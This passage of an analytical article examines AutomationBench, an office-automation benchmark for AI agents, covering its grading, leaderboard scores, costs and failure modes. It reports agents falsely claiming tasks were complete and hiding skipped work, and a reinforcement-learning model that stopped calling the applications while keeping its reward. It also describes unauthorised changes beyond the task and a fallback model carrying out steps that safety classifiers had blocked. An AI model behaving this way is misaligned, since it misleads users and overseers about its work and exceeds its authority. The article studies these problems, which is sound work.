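A grader that instead compared the agent's commands with a model solution could reject correct work, because most office tasks can be done in several ways. In the Meridian task, for example, an agent can look up the exchange rate before or after the tier with the same result. Pysklo and colleagues call such comparisons brittle for this reason, and point out that a matching list of commands does not guarantee that the intended change took place.

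AutomationBench grades the end state, regardless of how the agent reached it. An agent that updates a record five times gets the same score as one that updates it once, but the waste still shows in the cost per task, which Zapier reports separately.

Checking the final state misses some bad behaviour. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a customer's return without first obtaining the confirmation the policy requires, and the final database would still be correct. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that such a check overlooks the quality of the interaction. An agent that opens confidential salary records it does not need may also leave no trace in the data the grader inspects.

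### Why some checks are negative

Guardrails prevent an agent from succeeding by doing too much. An agent could otherwise send the Meridian notice to every address in the request and meet both email objectives without reading the routing policy. Shepard and Salimans call this the "shotgun approach".

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its own checks confirm only that the requested result exists, so an agent that creates the right record passes even if it also creates an unwanted second one. The paper recommends negative checks like AutomationBench's.

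But negative checks catch only the mistakes that the benchmark's makers thought to list. None of the six Meridian checks covers the two deals with similar names. An agent that marked all three Meridian deals as won would pass, even though it had recorded $245,000 in sales that had not happened.

Agent-Diff closes this gap by comparing all the data before and after the run. Any change that the task does not call for counts as a failure, except in fields such as timestamps that change on their own. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state, but this seems to be a mistake. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues require the final database to be identical to the one correct outcome, which should also catch unwanted changes. Both methods require the test designers to anticipate every acceptable change. Otherwise an agent could fail for adding a harmless note to a customer's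 record.

Unwanted changes are common enough to matter. In SABench, agents made at least one unauthorised change in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, where any change an agent makes before asking a question counts as unauthorised. Without those tasks, the rate is 4.1%, which better shows how often an agent does the job and also does something it shouldn't. Across all runs, whether or not they met the goal, the rate was 21.0% when related records were spread across several applications and 9.4% when the record was largely self-contained. AutomationBench's guardrails would catch some of these changes, but probably not all.

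Guardrails complicate partial scores because an agent that did nothing would still pass three of the six Meridian checks. It would fail under strict completion, but a simple count would give it half credit. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which reports results on version 1.0.6, notes that the scoring removes this unearned credit.

Zapier found another flaw in its scoring before the launch by training a model on the tasks with reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for high scores, so it tends to expose ways of getting them without completing the tasks. According to Prime Intellect's *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop*, the model almost stopped calling the applications, yet its reward stayed the same. The scoring counted work that the model had not done. Zapier corrected it, but Prime Intellect, which supplied the training software, does not explain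 the fault.

### What exact matching gains and loses

AutomationBench checks for exact text and specific values in the data, so the same end state always gets the same grade and grading costs almost nothing. Shepard and Salimans also did not want one model's score to depend on another model's assessment.

However, exact matching can reject good work. In the fire-drill task, the Slack notice must contain "Due: 2026-02-18", but the published request only asks the agent to let the channel know once it has created the task. Colleagues would understand "due 18 February", but the grader would fail it. The published version is simplified, so the full task may specify the format.

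It can also accept poor work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between matching a whole answer and checking that an answer contains the right text. Many of AutomationBench's message checks only look for the right text, so the agent can choose its own wording. But a Meridian notice that gave the price as "$132,000 or $156,000" would contain the correct figure and still be useless to the executive team. Such checks also can't measure whether a message is polite or clear.

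The standing instructions tell agents to list only the items they acted on and not to mention any they skipped. This probably stops an agent from failing a negative check by explaining, correctly, that it ignored a superseded email, although a manager in a real office might well want that explanation.

When an answer can be worded in many ways, WebArena instead uses a language model to decide whether it means the same as the reference, so "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" both count. WebArena reports that GPT-4 was almost perfect at this narrow task. A benchmark could use a model to check messages and keep exact checks for fields such as a deal's stage, which has only one correct value.

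## AutomationBench scores under three definitions of success

Two organisations publish results from AutomationBench's private tasks. Zapier ranks models by strict completion, while Artificial Analysis also gives credit for parts of a task. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 56% on Zapier's measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, the same model completed 94% of objectives and had a headline score of 79%. The three figures are compatible because each uses a different definition of success.

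### What each measure counts

Strict completion, the share of tasks in which every check passes, estimates how often a company could leave the agent's work unchanged.

Objectives completed is the share of a task's objectives that the agent achieves, averaged over all tasks. It excludes guardrails, so it measures how much of the requested work the agent did but not what damage the agent caused.

The headline score in AutomationBench-AA is also a share of objectives, but Artificial Analysis gives zero credit for any task in which the agent breaks a guardrail that the benchmark checks. We call this measure "violation-free objectives."

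The Meridian Corp task has three objectives and three guardrails. Suppose an agent attempts it four times.

| What the agent does | Strict completion | Violation-free objectives | Objectives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misses the support case on the parent account | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Sends both correct emails and an extra one to the head of sales | 0% | 0% | 100% |
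| Takes the customer's tier from the December row | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Average | 25% | 42% | 75% |

The same four runs score 25%, 42% or 75%, depending on the definition of success. Under strict completion, either an omission or an unwanted action fails the task. Artificial Analysis penalizes unwanted actions more than omissions. It gives two-thirds credit to an agent that leaves out the support case, but none to an agent that does everything and also emails the head of sales.

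### Strict completion from April to December 2026

In April 2026, Shepard and Salimans reported AutomationBench scores of 9.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 9.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.6% for GPT-5.4. Opus and Gemini completed largely different tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed, and Opus failed 70% of the tasks that Gemini completed. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to which model would suit a particular workflow.

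Scores rose quickly after that. In June, Anthropic published 17.4% for its new Claude Fable 5 and 12.9% for GPT-5.5, according to LLM Reference's *AutomationBench* page, which collects scores from many sources. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 41.4% in September. By mid-October Zapier had measured Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 51.3%.

On November 23, Gemini 4 Neon had the top score on Zapier's leaderboard, 56.32%, or 370 of the 657 private tasks. Google reports 56.3% and first place for the model, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). The leaders in each business area on Zapier's page had not changed by December 4, so Neon was probably still first overall.

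The best score in each area varies widely. Zapier's page of November 17 predates Neon's results, and its page of December 4 includes them.

| Business area | Best score, November 17 | Best score, December 4 | Leader on December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 64.00% | 68.00% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Operations | 68.00% | 68.00% | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Finance | 60.00% | 65.00% | Gemini 4 Neon |
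| Sales | 58.12% | 58.97% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Support | 46.00% | 46.00% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Human resources | 39.17% | 43.33% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

In April, Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief* advised businesses to choose a model by type of work because different vendors led different areas. By December, Google led five of the six areas.

Small differences in this table mean little. The percentages imply between 100 and 120 tasks per area, so the rise in sales from 58.12% to 58.97% is one extra task. Zapier also takes each model's best result at any reasoning setting, which favours lucky runs. Neon's best result came at its low setting in operations, medium in finance, and extra high in marketing. A company that used one setting for all its work would probably do somewhat worse than these scores.

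### Objectives and violations from July to November

Artificial Analysis began publishing its own results in July. In its launch announcement, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on violation-free objectives with 48.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 48.5%, Gemini 3.5 Flash with 42.6% and GPT-5.5 with 42.1%. Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives, so about a third of the objectives it met were in tasks where it also broke a guardrail.

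Every model in the July test broke guardrails, with averages ranging from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. One task can contain several violations, so an average of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of tasks had a violation.

By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led with 79.3%. Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon completed the largest share of objectives, at 94%. About a sixth of the objectives Neon met were in tasks with a violation, half of Fable 5's proportion in July. The leading models had become better at both completing objectives and avoiding unwanted changes.

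A low violation count alone does not show that a model performed well. In November, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b had the fewest violations, at 0.00 per task. All three are small models, and the most likely explanation is that they changed very little. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the number of objectives completed per violation. In July, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best ratio, at 15.0, and Opus 4.8 had 13.5.

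### Why the scores do not form one trend

The best agents' headline scores were 9.9% in April, 48.6% in July and 79.3% in November. The April score is not comparable with the later two because it measures strict completion, while they measure violation-free objectives. Comparing the same model's scores under both measures shows how much of the apparent rise comes from the change of measure.

| Model | Strict completion | Violation-free objectives |
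|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% (April) | about 38% (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.9% (June) | 42.1% (July) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% (June) | 48.6% (July) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 56.3% (November) | 79.3% (November) |

The leading score rose substantially, from 9.9% to 56.3% on strict completion and from 48.6% to 79.3% on violation-free objectives. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not become four times as capable between April and July.

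Mixing scores from the public tasks with scores from the harder private ones causes a similar problem. EvalScope's documentation for running the public tasks describes the resulting scores as "directional rather than leaderboard-identical".

LLM Reference ranks both kinds of score together, although it labels many of them. It lists Nanbeige4.3-33B, at 54.2%, above Gemini 4 Argon, at 51.3%. But Nanbeige's developer measured its score on the 600 public tasks and did not specify a harness, while Zapier measured Argon's on the private tasks, so these figures don't show which model is better.

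The same page displays a "snapshot trend" of +14.90 points between October 16 and October 26, although no model improved by that much in those ten days. The figure equals the difference between Nanbeige's 54.2% and the 39.3% scored by Beam 1.0, a model from a different company, Reflection.

Shepard and Salimans promised to keep fixing faulty tasks and to number major changes, and the current leaderboard uses version 1.0.6. The April scores carry no version number, so some of the rise since then could come from corrected tasks. The corrections probably do not explain most of the rise, because scores also rose considerably among models tested on version 1.0.6. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on that version, and Neon scored 56.3%.

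Comparisons between business areas can go wrong in the same way. In July, Artificial Analysis called finance the hardest area because the models it tested completed only about a third of finance objectives, compared with around 60% in support and operations. In December, the best strict score was 65% in finance and 46% in support. Finance may have become easier for agents, but the July figures average the share of objectives completed across strong and weak models, while the December figures are the best model's strict score in each area.

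### How small errors add up

Neon completes 94% of objectives but fails more than two in five tasks under strict completion. Most of the difference arises because missing a single objective fails the whole task.

A typical private task seems to have about ten objectives. In July, Opus 4.8 broke 0.55 guardrails per task and completed 13.5 objectives per violation, which works out to 7.4 objectives per task. If that was roughly 73% of the total, the share Fable 5 completed, each task had about ten objectives on average.

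If errors were independent, an agent with a 94% chance of meeting each of ten objectives would meet all ten about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). At 97% per objective, it would meet all ten about 74% of the time, and at 73%, only about 4%. This helps explain why strict scores were so low in the spring and then climbed so fast. Once an agent meets most objectives, each further improvement lets it complete many more tasks.

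The calculation is only an illustration, because real errors cluster, as with the tier mistake in the Meridian task. Across 100 tasks with ten objectives each, an agent that completes 94% of the objectives misses 60. It completes 40 tasks if each miss falls in a different task, but 94 if all the misses fall in the same six.

Fable 5's results suggest that its errors cluster substantially. It completed 73% of objectives, so if its errors were independent, its strict score would have been about 4%, and guardrail violations would have lowered that further. Its published score was 17.4%. Neon's 56% is close to the 54% in the illustration, but this is partly a coincidence, since strict completion also requires the agent to respect every guardrail.

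The two organisations' figures for Neon also show roughly how it fails. The 15-point gap between its 94% and 79% scores is credit for objectives it met in tasks where it broke a guardrail. Each task can add at most its full credit to that gap, so Neon broke a guardrail in at least 15% of tasks. It completed another 56% in full, which leaves at most 29% in which it broke no guardrail but left an objective unmet.

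Tests of other kinds of work show similar gaps. On *Android Bench 2.0*, a programming test from Android Developers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 32.7% of tasks, but its average run got 84.7% of the way to a complete solution.

### Cost per task

Both leaderboards list a cost per task, the average amount the tester spends on the model's input and output for one attempt. It depends on the price and on how much text the model processes. In April, Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost more per task than Opus 4.7 because it wrote much more, and that it also completed fewer tasks.

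The listed cost includes failed attempts, so dividing it by the strict score gives the cost per completed task. For Opus 4.7 in April, that was $1.80 ÷ 0.099, or about $18. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score but cost $0.54 per attempt, or under $6 per completed task. In November, Zapier listed the leader at $1.69 per attempt, or $3 per completed task. The runner-up scored 54.34% at $0.88 per attempt, or about $1.60 per completed task.

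For most office work, these sums are small compared with the cost of finding and fixing the failures. Neither leaderboard measures that cost. If an agent leaves 44% of tasks wrong or unfinished, someone has to check its work to find them.

Zapier ranks models at list prices, which can be slightly misleading because some Gemini models were on promotion. Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting cost $1.70 per task at list price and $0.85 with the discount.

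### When another model does part of the work

Claude Fable 5.1's score of 31.4% includes work done by another model. Anthropic runs its most capable models with safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests classified as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers also block some harmless requests, because the company chose a wide safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

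*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how some testers counted each refusal by the earlier Fable 5 as a failure, while others used a fallback, letting an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In Artificial Analysis' July test, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 18% of tasks, compared with roughly 8% across the firm's general set of tests. Artificial Analysis thinks this probably explains why Fable 5 barely beat Opus 4.8.

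Zapier used Claude Opus 5 as the fallback for Fable 5.1. Opus 5 carried out the steps that the classifier had blocked, and Fable 5.1 then finished the task. This happened in 260 of the 657 tasks, or about 40%, and Zapier counted any that succeeded towards the 31.4%. The listed cost covers only Fable 5.1, so the combination cost more than that.

Zapier does not report how many of the roughly 206 completed tasks involved Opus 5. If the success rate was the same with and without Opus 5, Fable 5.1 completed about 125 tasks alone, and its score would be 19% with every refusal counted as a failure. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the refused tasks may have been unusually hard or easy.

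Zapier excludes Fable 5.1 from its rankings by business area as "not directly comparable". It includes the newer Claude Fable 5.2, which ran with Anthropic's default fallbacks on every request and came second in marketing on November 17 with 62%. The distinction is reasonable, because a default fallback is part of the service that customers buy, but Zapier does not specify in its notes how often Fable 5.2 used one. The score with fallbacks is the right one for a company choosing a service if it would have them switched on, but comparing the models themselves requires the share of tasks that each one completed alone.

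### Which measure to compare with a claim

The right measure depends on what the vendor promises. If an agent is supposed to run workflows on its own, the relevant figure is the strict completion rate in the nearest business area, because nobody will correct a nearly finished task. The best available score for human resources is 43%, far below what most buyers would expect from an "autonomous" agent.

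Other products prepare work for a person to approve. Mostly Serious recommended this arrangement in April, with staff responsible for sending, approving and publishing. The objectives-completed score is more informative for these products, since a reviewer can supply what is missing. It still overstates the benefit, because the reviewer has to check all ten objectives to find the one the agent missed, and AutomationBench does not measure that checking time.

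The violation-free objectives measure suits work in which omissions come to light and are easy to fix but unwanted actions are hard to undo. For example, someone can add a missing customer record the next day but can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. However, the measure doesn't account for how serious a violation is. An agent that posts a fire-drill notice in the wrong Slack channel loses all credit for the task, just as it would for adding a superseded drill to the calendar of work.

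A vendor can truthfully quote whichever figure is highest, so a buyer should ask which measure, task set and version it comes from. Model developers can request a verified run on the private tasks, according to Clifton, so they have little excuse for offering only a public score. Zapier tested Gemini 4 Neon in its own harness, so another company's product built on Neon could score higher or lower than 56%, and the vendor would have to test it separately to find out.

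## How agents fail and why they report success

In December 2026, the best agent on AutomationBench left about 44% of tasks wrong or unfinished. Its score doesn't show which mistakes it made or whether it reported them. Shepard and Salimans studied both questions in April, and other researchers have since tested newer models on other kinds of work.

### Five ways to fail a task

Agents often give up after a generic search. In the Meridian Corp task, the company's routing policy is in an email. An agent that searches the inbox for "company rules" and finds nothing may conclude that there is no policy, even though a search for "escalation" would have found the email.

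Agents also assume that data is where companies usually keep it. An agent may look for a customer's details in the sales database when the company records them in a spreadsheet.

When a task involves a list, such as 12 emails or 8 sales leads, agents often handle some of the items correctly and then write a summary as if they had handled them all.

Agents paraphrase text that has to be exact. In the task about two clashing meetings, the agent must put "[RESCHEDULED]" in front of the title of the meeting it moves and include both meetings' IDs in a Slack message. An agent that writes "Q1 Product Review (moved)" and leaves out the IDs fails, although a colleague would understand what it meant. The exact wording can matter in a real company if other software searches for the tag.

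The same task shows how an agent can miss a rule that overrides the obvious choice. The company's spreadsheet gives top priority to any meeting with a senior executive, so the agent should keep the strategy session, which the chief technology officer is attending, and move the meeting with outside partners. Without that rule, it would make sense to move the strategy session because it is internal.

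Shepard and Salimans describe the first four failures as common but don't count them. They built overriding rules into the tasks as one of the difficulties. Their paper therefore doesn't show which failure accounts for the most failed tasks.

### What the diagnostic experiments isolate

An agent could fail because it can't operate the applications, can't find the right commands, or can't work out what the task requires. Shepard and Salimans ran several easier versions of the test that help separate these causes.

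| Condition | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tools | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Zapier's own, simpler tool descriptions | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Only the Zapier tools that the task needs | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| Hints about which endpoints to call | about 80–100% | not given |
| Separate set of simple tasks | 97% | not given |

Haiku's 97% on the simple tasks shows that even a small model can operate the simulated applications. But these tasks remove irrelevant data, similar names and overriding rules all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them causes the most failures.

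Narrowing the tools tests whether agents fail because they can't find the right commands. Gemini's score rose by about half, but most of the gain came from the simpler descriptions. Limiting the tools to the necessary ones added only 1.5 points, and scores vary by about 1% between runs. Part of that small gain may also come from the shorter list revealing which applications matter. Even with these changes, Gemini failed 86% of tasks.

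Hints had by far the largest effect, even though they leave out the values to enter. Haiku scored 3.8% with the right tools but no hints, so most of its improvement probably came from learning what to do with the tools. For example, an agent given a hint to list the emails learns that the inbox contains something it needs.

The main weakness in April was therefore working out which steps a task required and where to look. The hints don't separate poor planning from giving up too early, because an agent that knows the policy is in the inbox also has a reason to keep searching. The mix of causes may be different for the models that now complete more than half of the tasks.

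### Recovery from errors

Agents are fairly good at recovering when an application reports an error. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, which makes software for developing APIs, tested 19 models on 467 tasks, with five attempts at each. Each task begins with a command that has just failed. In one, a request for data fails because the agent's access token, a kind of temporary password, has expired. The error message names the command that renews it.

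The agents passed 84.6% of attempts on tasks that mainly tested error recovery, such as waiting and retrying. Their weakest skill was choosing between similar-looking options, at 76.1%. Without a group of tasks that no model passed, the rates rise to 89.3% for error recovery and 80.5% for choosing between similar options.

Wan and colleagues made every error message truthful and ensured that agents could discover each requirement. Real software often doesn't meet these conditions. AutomationBench's traps mostly produce no error message; for example, an email to the wrong team is sent normally. This may explain why agents can recover well from errors and still score badly on AutomationBench.

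The pass rate fell from 93% on single tasks to 74% on 20-step workflows, excluding workflows that no model passed. In 77% of the 219 failed runs on these long workflows, the agent left the data in the correct state but returned a wrong or incomplete answer. AutomationBench would have passed those runs, because it does not grade the closing message. Almost all of these runs came from two of the nine simulated settings, so the problem may be specific to the tasks in those settings.

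Many failures came from inconsistency. Every model passed 85% or more of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share of tasks passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%, depending on the model.

The agents could also stop and ask a question or report that they were blocked, but they did so in only 7 of the 219 failed runs. In the other 212, they submitted an answer.

### False reports of completion

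An agent makes a false report of completion when it says that a task is done but the end state is wrong. An ordinary error is a mistake in the work itself, which the agent may still report honestly. A false report is deliberate deception only if the agent has information that the work is wrong and tries to make the user believe otherwise. Four possible runs of the Meridian task show the differences.

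| What the agent did | What it reported | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Could not find the routing policy, so sent no notice | The notice still needs to go out | Failure, honestly reported |
| Relied on the outdated December tier and emailed the wrong team | The right team has the notice | False report caused by an ordinary error |
| Never searched for support cases | It checked and found no open cases | False report that its own record contradicts |
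| Noted in its reasoning that a notice was missing | Everything is done | False report with evidence of deception |

Graders need the record of the run, not just the end state, to distinguish the last three. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as an "overclaim" if the agent's own record contradicts it, whatever the agent intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses "deception" for any response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Because these definitions differ, the two sources' percentages are not directly comparable.

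On AutomationBench, agents falsely reported success in most of their failures in April. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that agents reported all their real successes.

| Model | Tasks completed | Failures reported as successes | False reports as a share of all tasks | Completion reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | 72% | 65% | 13% |
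| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 91% | 82% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 84% | 78% | 9% |

When these agents reported that they had finished a task, they were right only about one time in ten. Staff or customers then have to discover the errors later, when they often cost more to fix.

AutomationBench may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Its standing instructions tell agents not to ask questions or mention items they skipped, which could discourage honest reports. Some failures are also minor, such as a date in the wrong format. Shepard and Salimans don't explain how they classified the closing messages.

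Zapier's leaderboard page of December 4 still gives only the April shares. Completion reports are probably more reliable now than in April, simply because agents complete more tasks. For example, if Gemini 4 Neon reported 80% of its failures as successes, about 62% of its completion reports would still be true.

How often agents falsely claim success varies widely between models and tasks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by models from before April. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. On AppWorld, older coding agents that could report either success or failure claimed success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs Advani counted.

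The best evidence on later models comes from Smyth and colleagues, who asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service, and checked which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. All the files fitted within the models' memory limits, so the agents could have read everything. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, they left at least one file unopened. The agents gave a misleading account in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews: in 52.8% they falsely claimed the review was complete, and in 27.5% they didn't mention the unopened files.

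| Model | Reviews left incomplete | Incomplete reviews that were misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 95% |

Gemini refused three of the five assignments, so its figures come from the other two. None of the models that led AutomationBench in December took part.

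Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the assignments demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates shouldn't be applied to office work in general.

### Why agents stop early and overstate their work

Some agents may report success because they misjudge their progress, while others may do so because a run normally ends with "done." *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents that move around and handle objects, found many false reports of success from agents that had made no progress. The results fit either explanation.

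Training may also reward false reports, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score. Suppose an agent handles six of eight sales leads and writes a confident summary that leaves out the other two. A grader that sees only the summary may give it full marks, while an agent that did the same work but admitted missing two leads would score lower. Repeated over many tasks, this teaches the model to report work as complete even when it isn't.

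OpenAI acknowledges this risk. Its model o3 sometimes reported completing tasks that it hadn't completed. For GPT-5, OpenAI added training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for reporting that it couldn't complete them. On coding tasks, the rate of deceptive responses fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for GPT-5's reasoning version. When web-browsing tools were broken, the rate fell from 61% to 11%. This is good evidence that rewards affect honesty, although the two models differ in other ways.

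The improvement may not carry over to long tasks that are possible but tedious. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, yet 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training could also fail if the tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, because it would never learn the difference between finishing a task and saying it had. They tested neither explanation.

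*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (April 2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, Opus 4.6 skipped the harder parts of large tasks and then presented the work as complete. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically answered at once that it had not. Although the model had this information, Greenblatt suspects learned shortcuts and rationalisation more than an intention to deceive. These are one researcher's observations on unusually difficult work, but they suggest that asking the agent directly what it left out is a simple precaution.

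Early stopping also varies widely by model. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build whole software projects, Qwen3-Thinking declared 49% of its tasks finished within 100 turns, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did this. GPT-5 had a different problem and never formally finished 84.5% of its tasks.

Giving an agent more steps doesn't necessarily help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested mostly small models with an information source that kept failing. With twice as many steps, agents that knew their step limit made roughly twice as many calls to the failing source and succeeded no more often. A useful instruction would have to tell the agent to try another source.

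### Whether agents can check their own work

Agents check their work but miss many of their own errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The researchers identified when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution and ran the official grader on it. They could then compare the agent's own check with the grader's result.

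The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. When a check found an error, the error was real 92.7% of the time, but when it found none, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

Self-checking is still worthwhile. Success rates rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Luo and colleagues also trained three small models on examples in which a stronger model took over their unfinished work, checked it and repaired it, which raised their scores by 10 to 17 points. A company should let its agents check their work, but it shouldn't treat a passed check as proof that the work is correct.

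### Using another model as a checker

A second model might notice errors that the first one missed. AutomationBench seems at first to support this idea, because Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved largely different tasks. Shepard and Salimans measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tasks both models solved divided by the number at least one solved. The index was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means the two sets have no tasks in common and 1 means they are identical.

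Out of 100 tasks, that means both models solved about 3, only Opus solved 7, only Gemini solved 7 and neither solved 83. Together they could complete about 17 tasks instead of 10, if someone could tell which result was right. But Gemini also failed about 83 of the 90 tasks that Opus failed. It might still recognise some of Opus's mistakes, since checking can be easier than doing the work, but the low overlap is only weak evidence that it would. Part of the difference in which tasks they solved is also chance, because each model was run only once.

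Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 25% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept 6.3% of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 13.0%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 11.1%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%. Improving the models' accuracy can therefore help more than reducing the correlation between their errors.

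The correlations in this example come from the study, which tested 15 models with downloadable weights. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activity, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly with another method. When the researchers compared written answers instead, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. The statements were short factual claims, so these figures don't translate directly to office work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

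An agent's own account can also mislead a checker. Advani asked five language models to read records of customer-service runs and identify false reports. They did little better than guessing, mainly because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. Staff who reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false reports using a simple program trained on word patterns, compared with 13% using the best language model. Half of the runs the program flagged would be false alarms, and it needs new training examples for each area of work.

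*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by hiding the agent's account from the checker, a separate run of a model that sees only the request and the saved files and data. The checker caught a calendar import that had saved only 8 of 14 events. With Claude Opus 4.8 on 108 desktop tasks, strict success was 23.1% without the checker and 26.9% with it, a gain of four tasks.

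However, the checker approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It was good at detecting missing files and unsaved changes but poor at detecting wrong values, because it tended to misread the source in the same way as the agent. A checker of this kind would probably detect a missing Meridian notice, but it could easily accept one based on the wrong tier.

Specialised checkers have had better results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents a small model, trained on examples of failed runs, that picks the best of several attempts. Its picks scored 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. A company could use this method only where it can discard the rejected attempts, for example by running them on a copy of its data, and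 not for actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

Another approach is to require evidence before an agent may report completion. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) requires the agent to link every claim in its answer to a recorded tool result, and a program then recomputes the claimed value from that record. On artificial test tasks, agents stopped early without adequate support in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under an ordinary controller. They also completed slightly more tasks with proper support (97 of 132, compared with 92). This requirement would stop an agent from falsely claiming that it had searched for support cases, but not necessarily from citing the outdated December row, which is a genuine record containing the wrong answer.

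## What other tests of office work show

AutomationBench's low scores could come from something peculiar to its tasks, and other tests give very different results. GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench. In three other tests from late 2026, it scored 98% on editing office documents, passed about 62% of its attempts at everyday errands, and completed under 8% of its assignments in a simulated software company. Since the model was the same each time, the differences must come from the work, the scoring and the setup around the model.

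### Clean, fully specified work

The best agents now do well-defined office work almost perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each task supplies a short brief and the files to edit. In a simplified example, the agent has to fill in the June total in a particular cell of a spreadsheet and save it. The agent sees only screenshots and works by clicking and typing. A program then checks the saved file item by item and gives partial credit.

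GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Opus lost points on only two of the 52 tasks, both of which involve following a drawn line, so it would still score at least 96% without partial credit.

These results also cover working through the screen, which AutomationBench leaves out because its agents use only APIs. Five of the models, including Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen was a bigger problem, causing between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. When the top models could edit the files with code instead of working through the screen, they scored 2 to 3 points higher at a third to a half of the cost. For Opus, the cost per attempt fell from $2.90 to $0.94.

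Agents seldom reported their mistakes, even on these simple tasks. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, agents reported 349 (87%) as done without mentioning any limitation. Many of these false reports were probably ordinary errors, since an agent that misreads a number may not notice anything wrong. Running the task again would not reveal many of these errors, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

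### Messy workspaces

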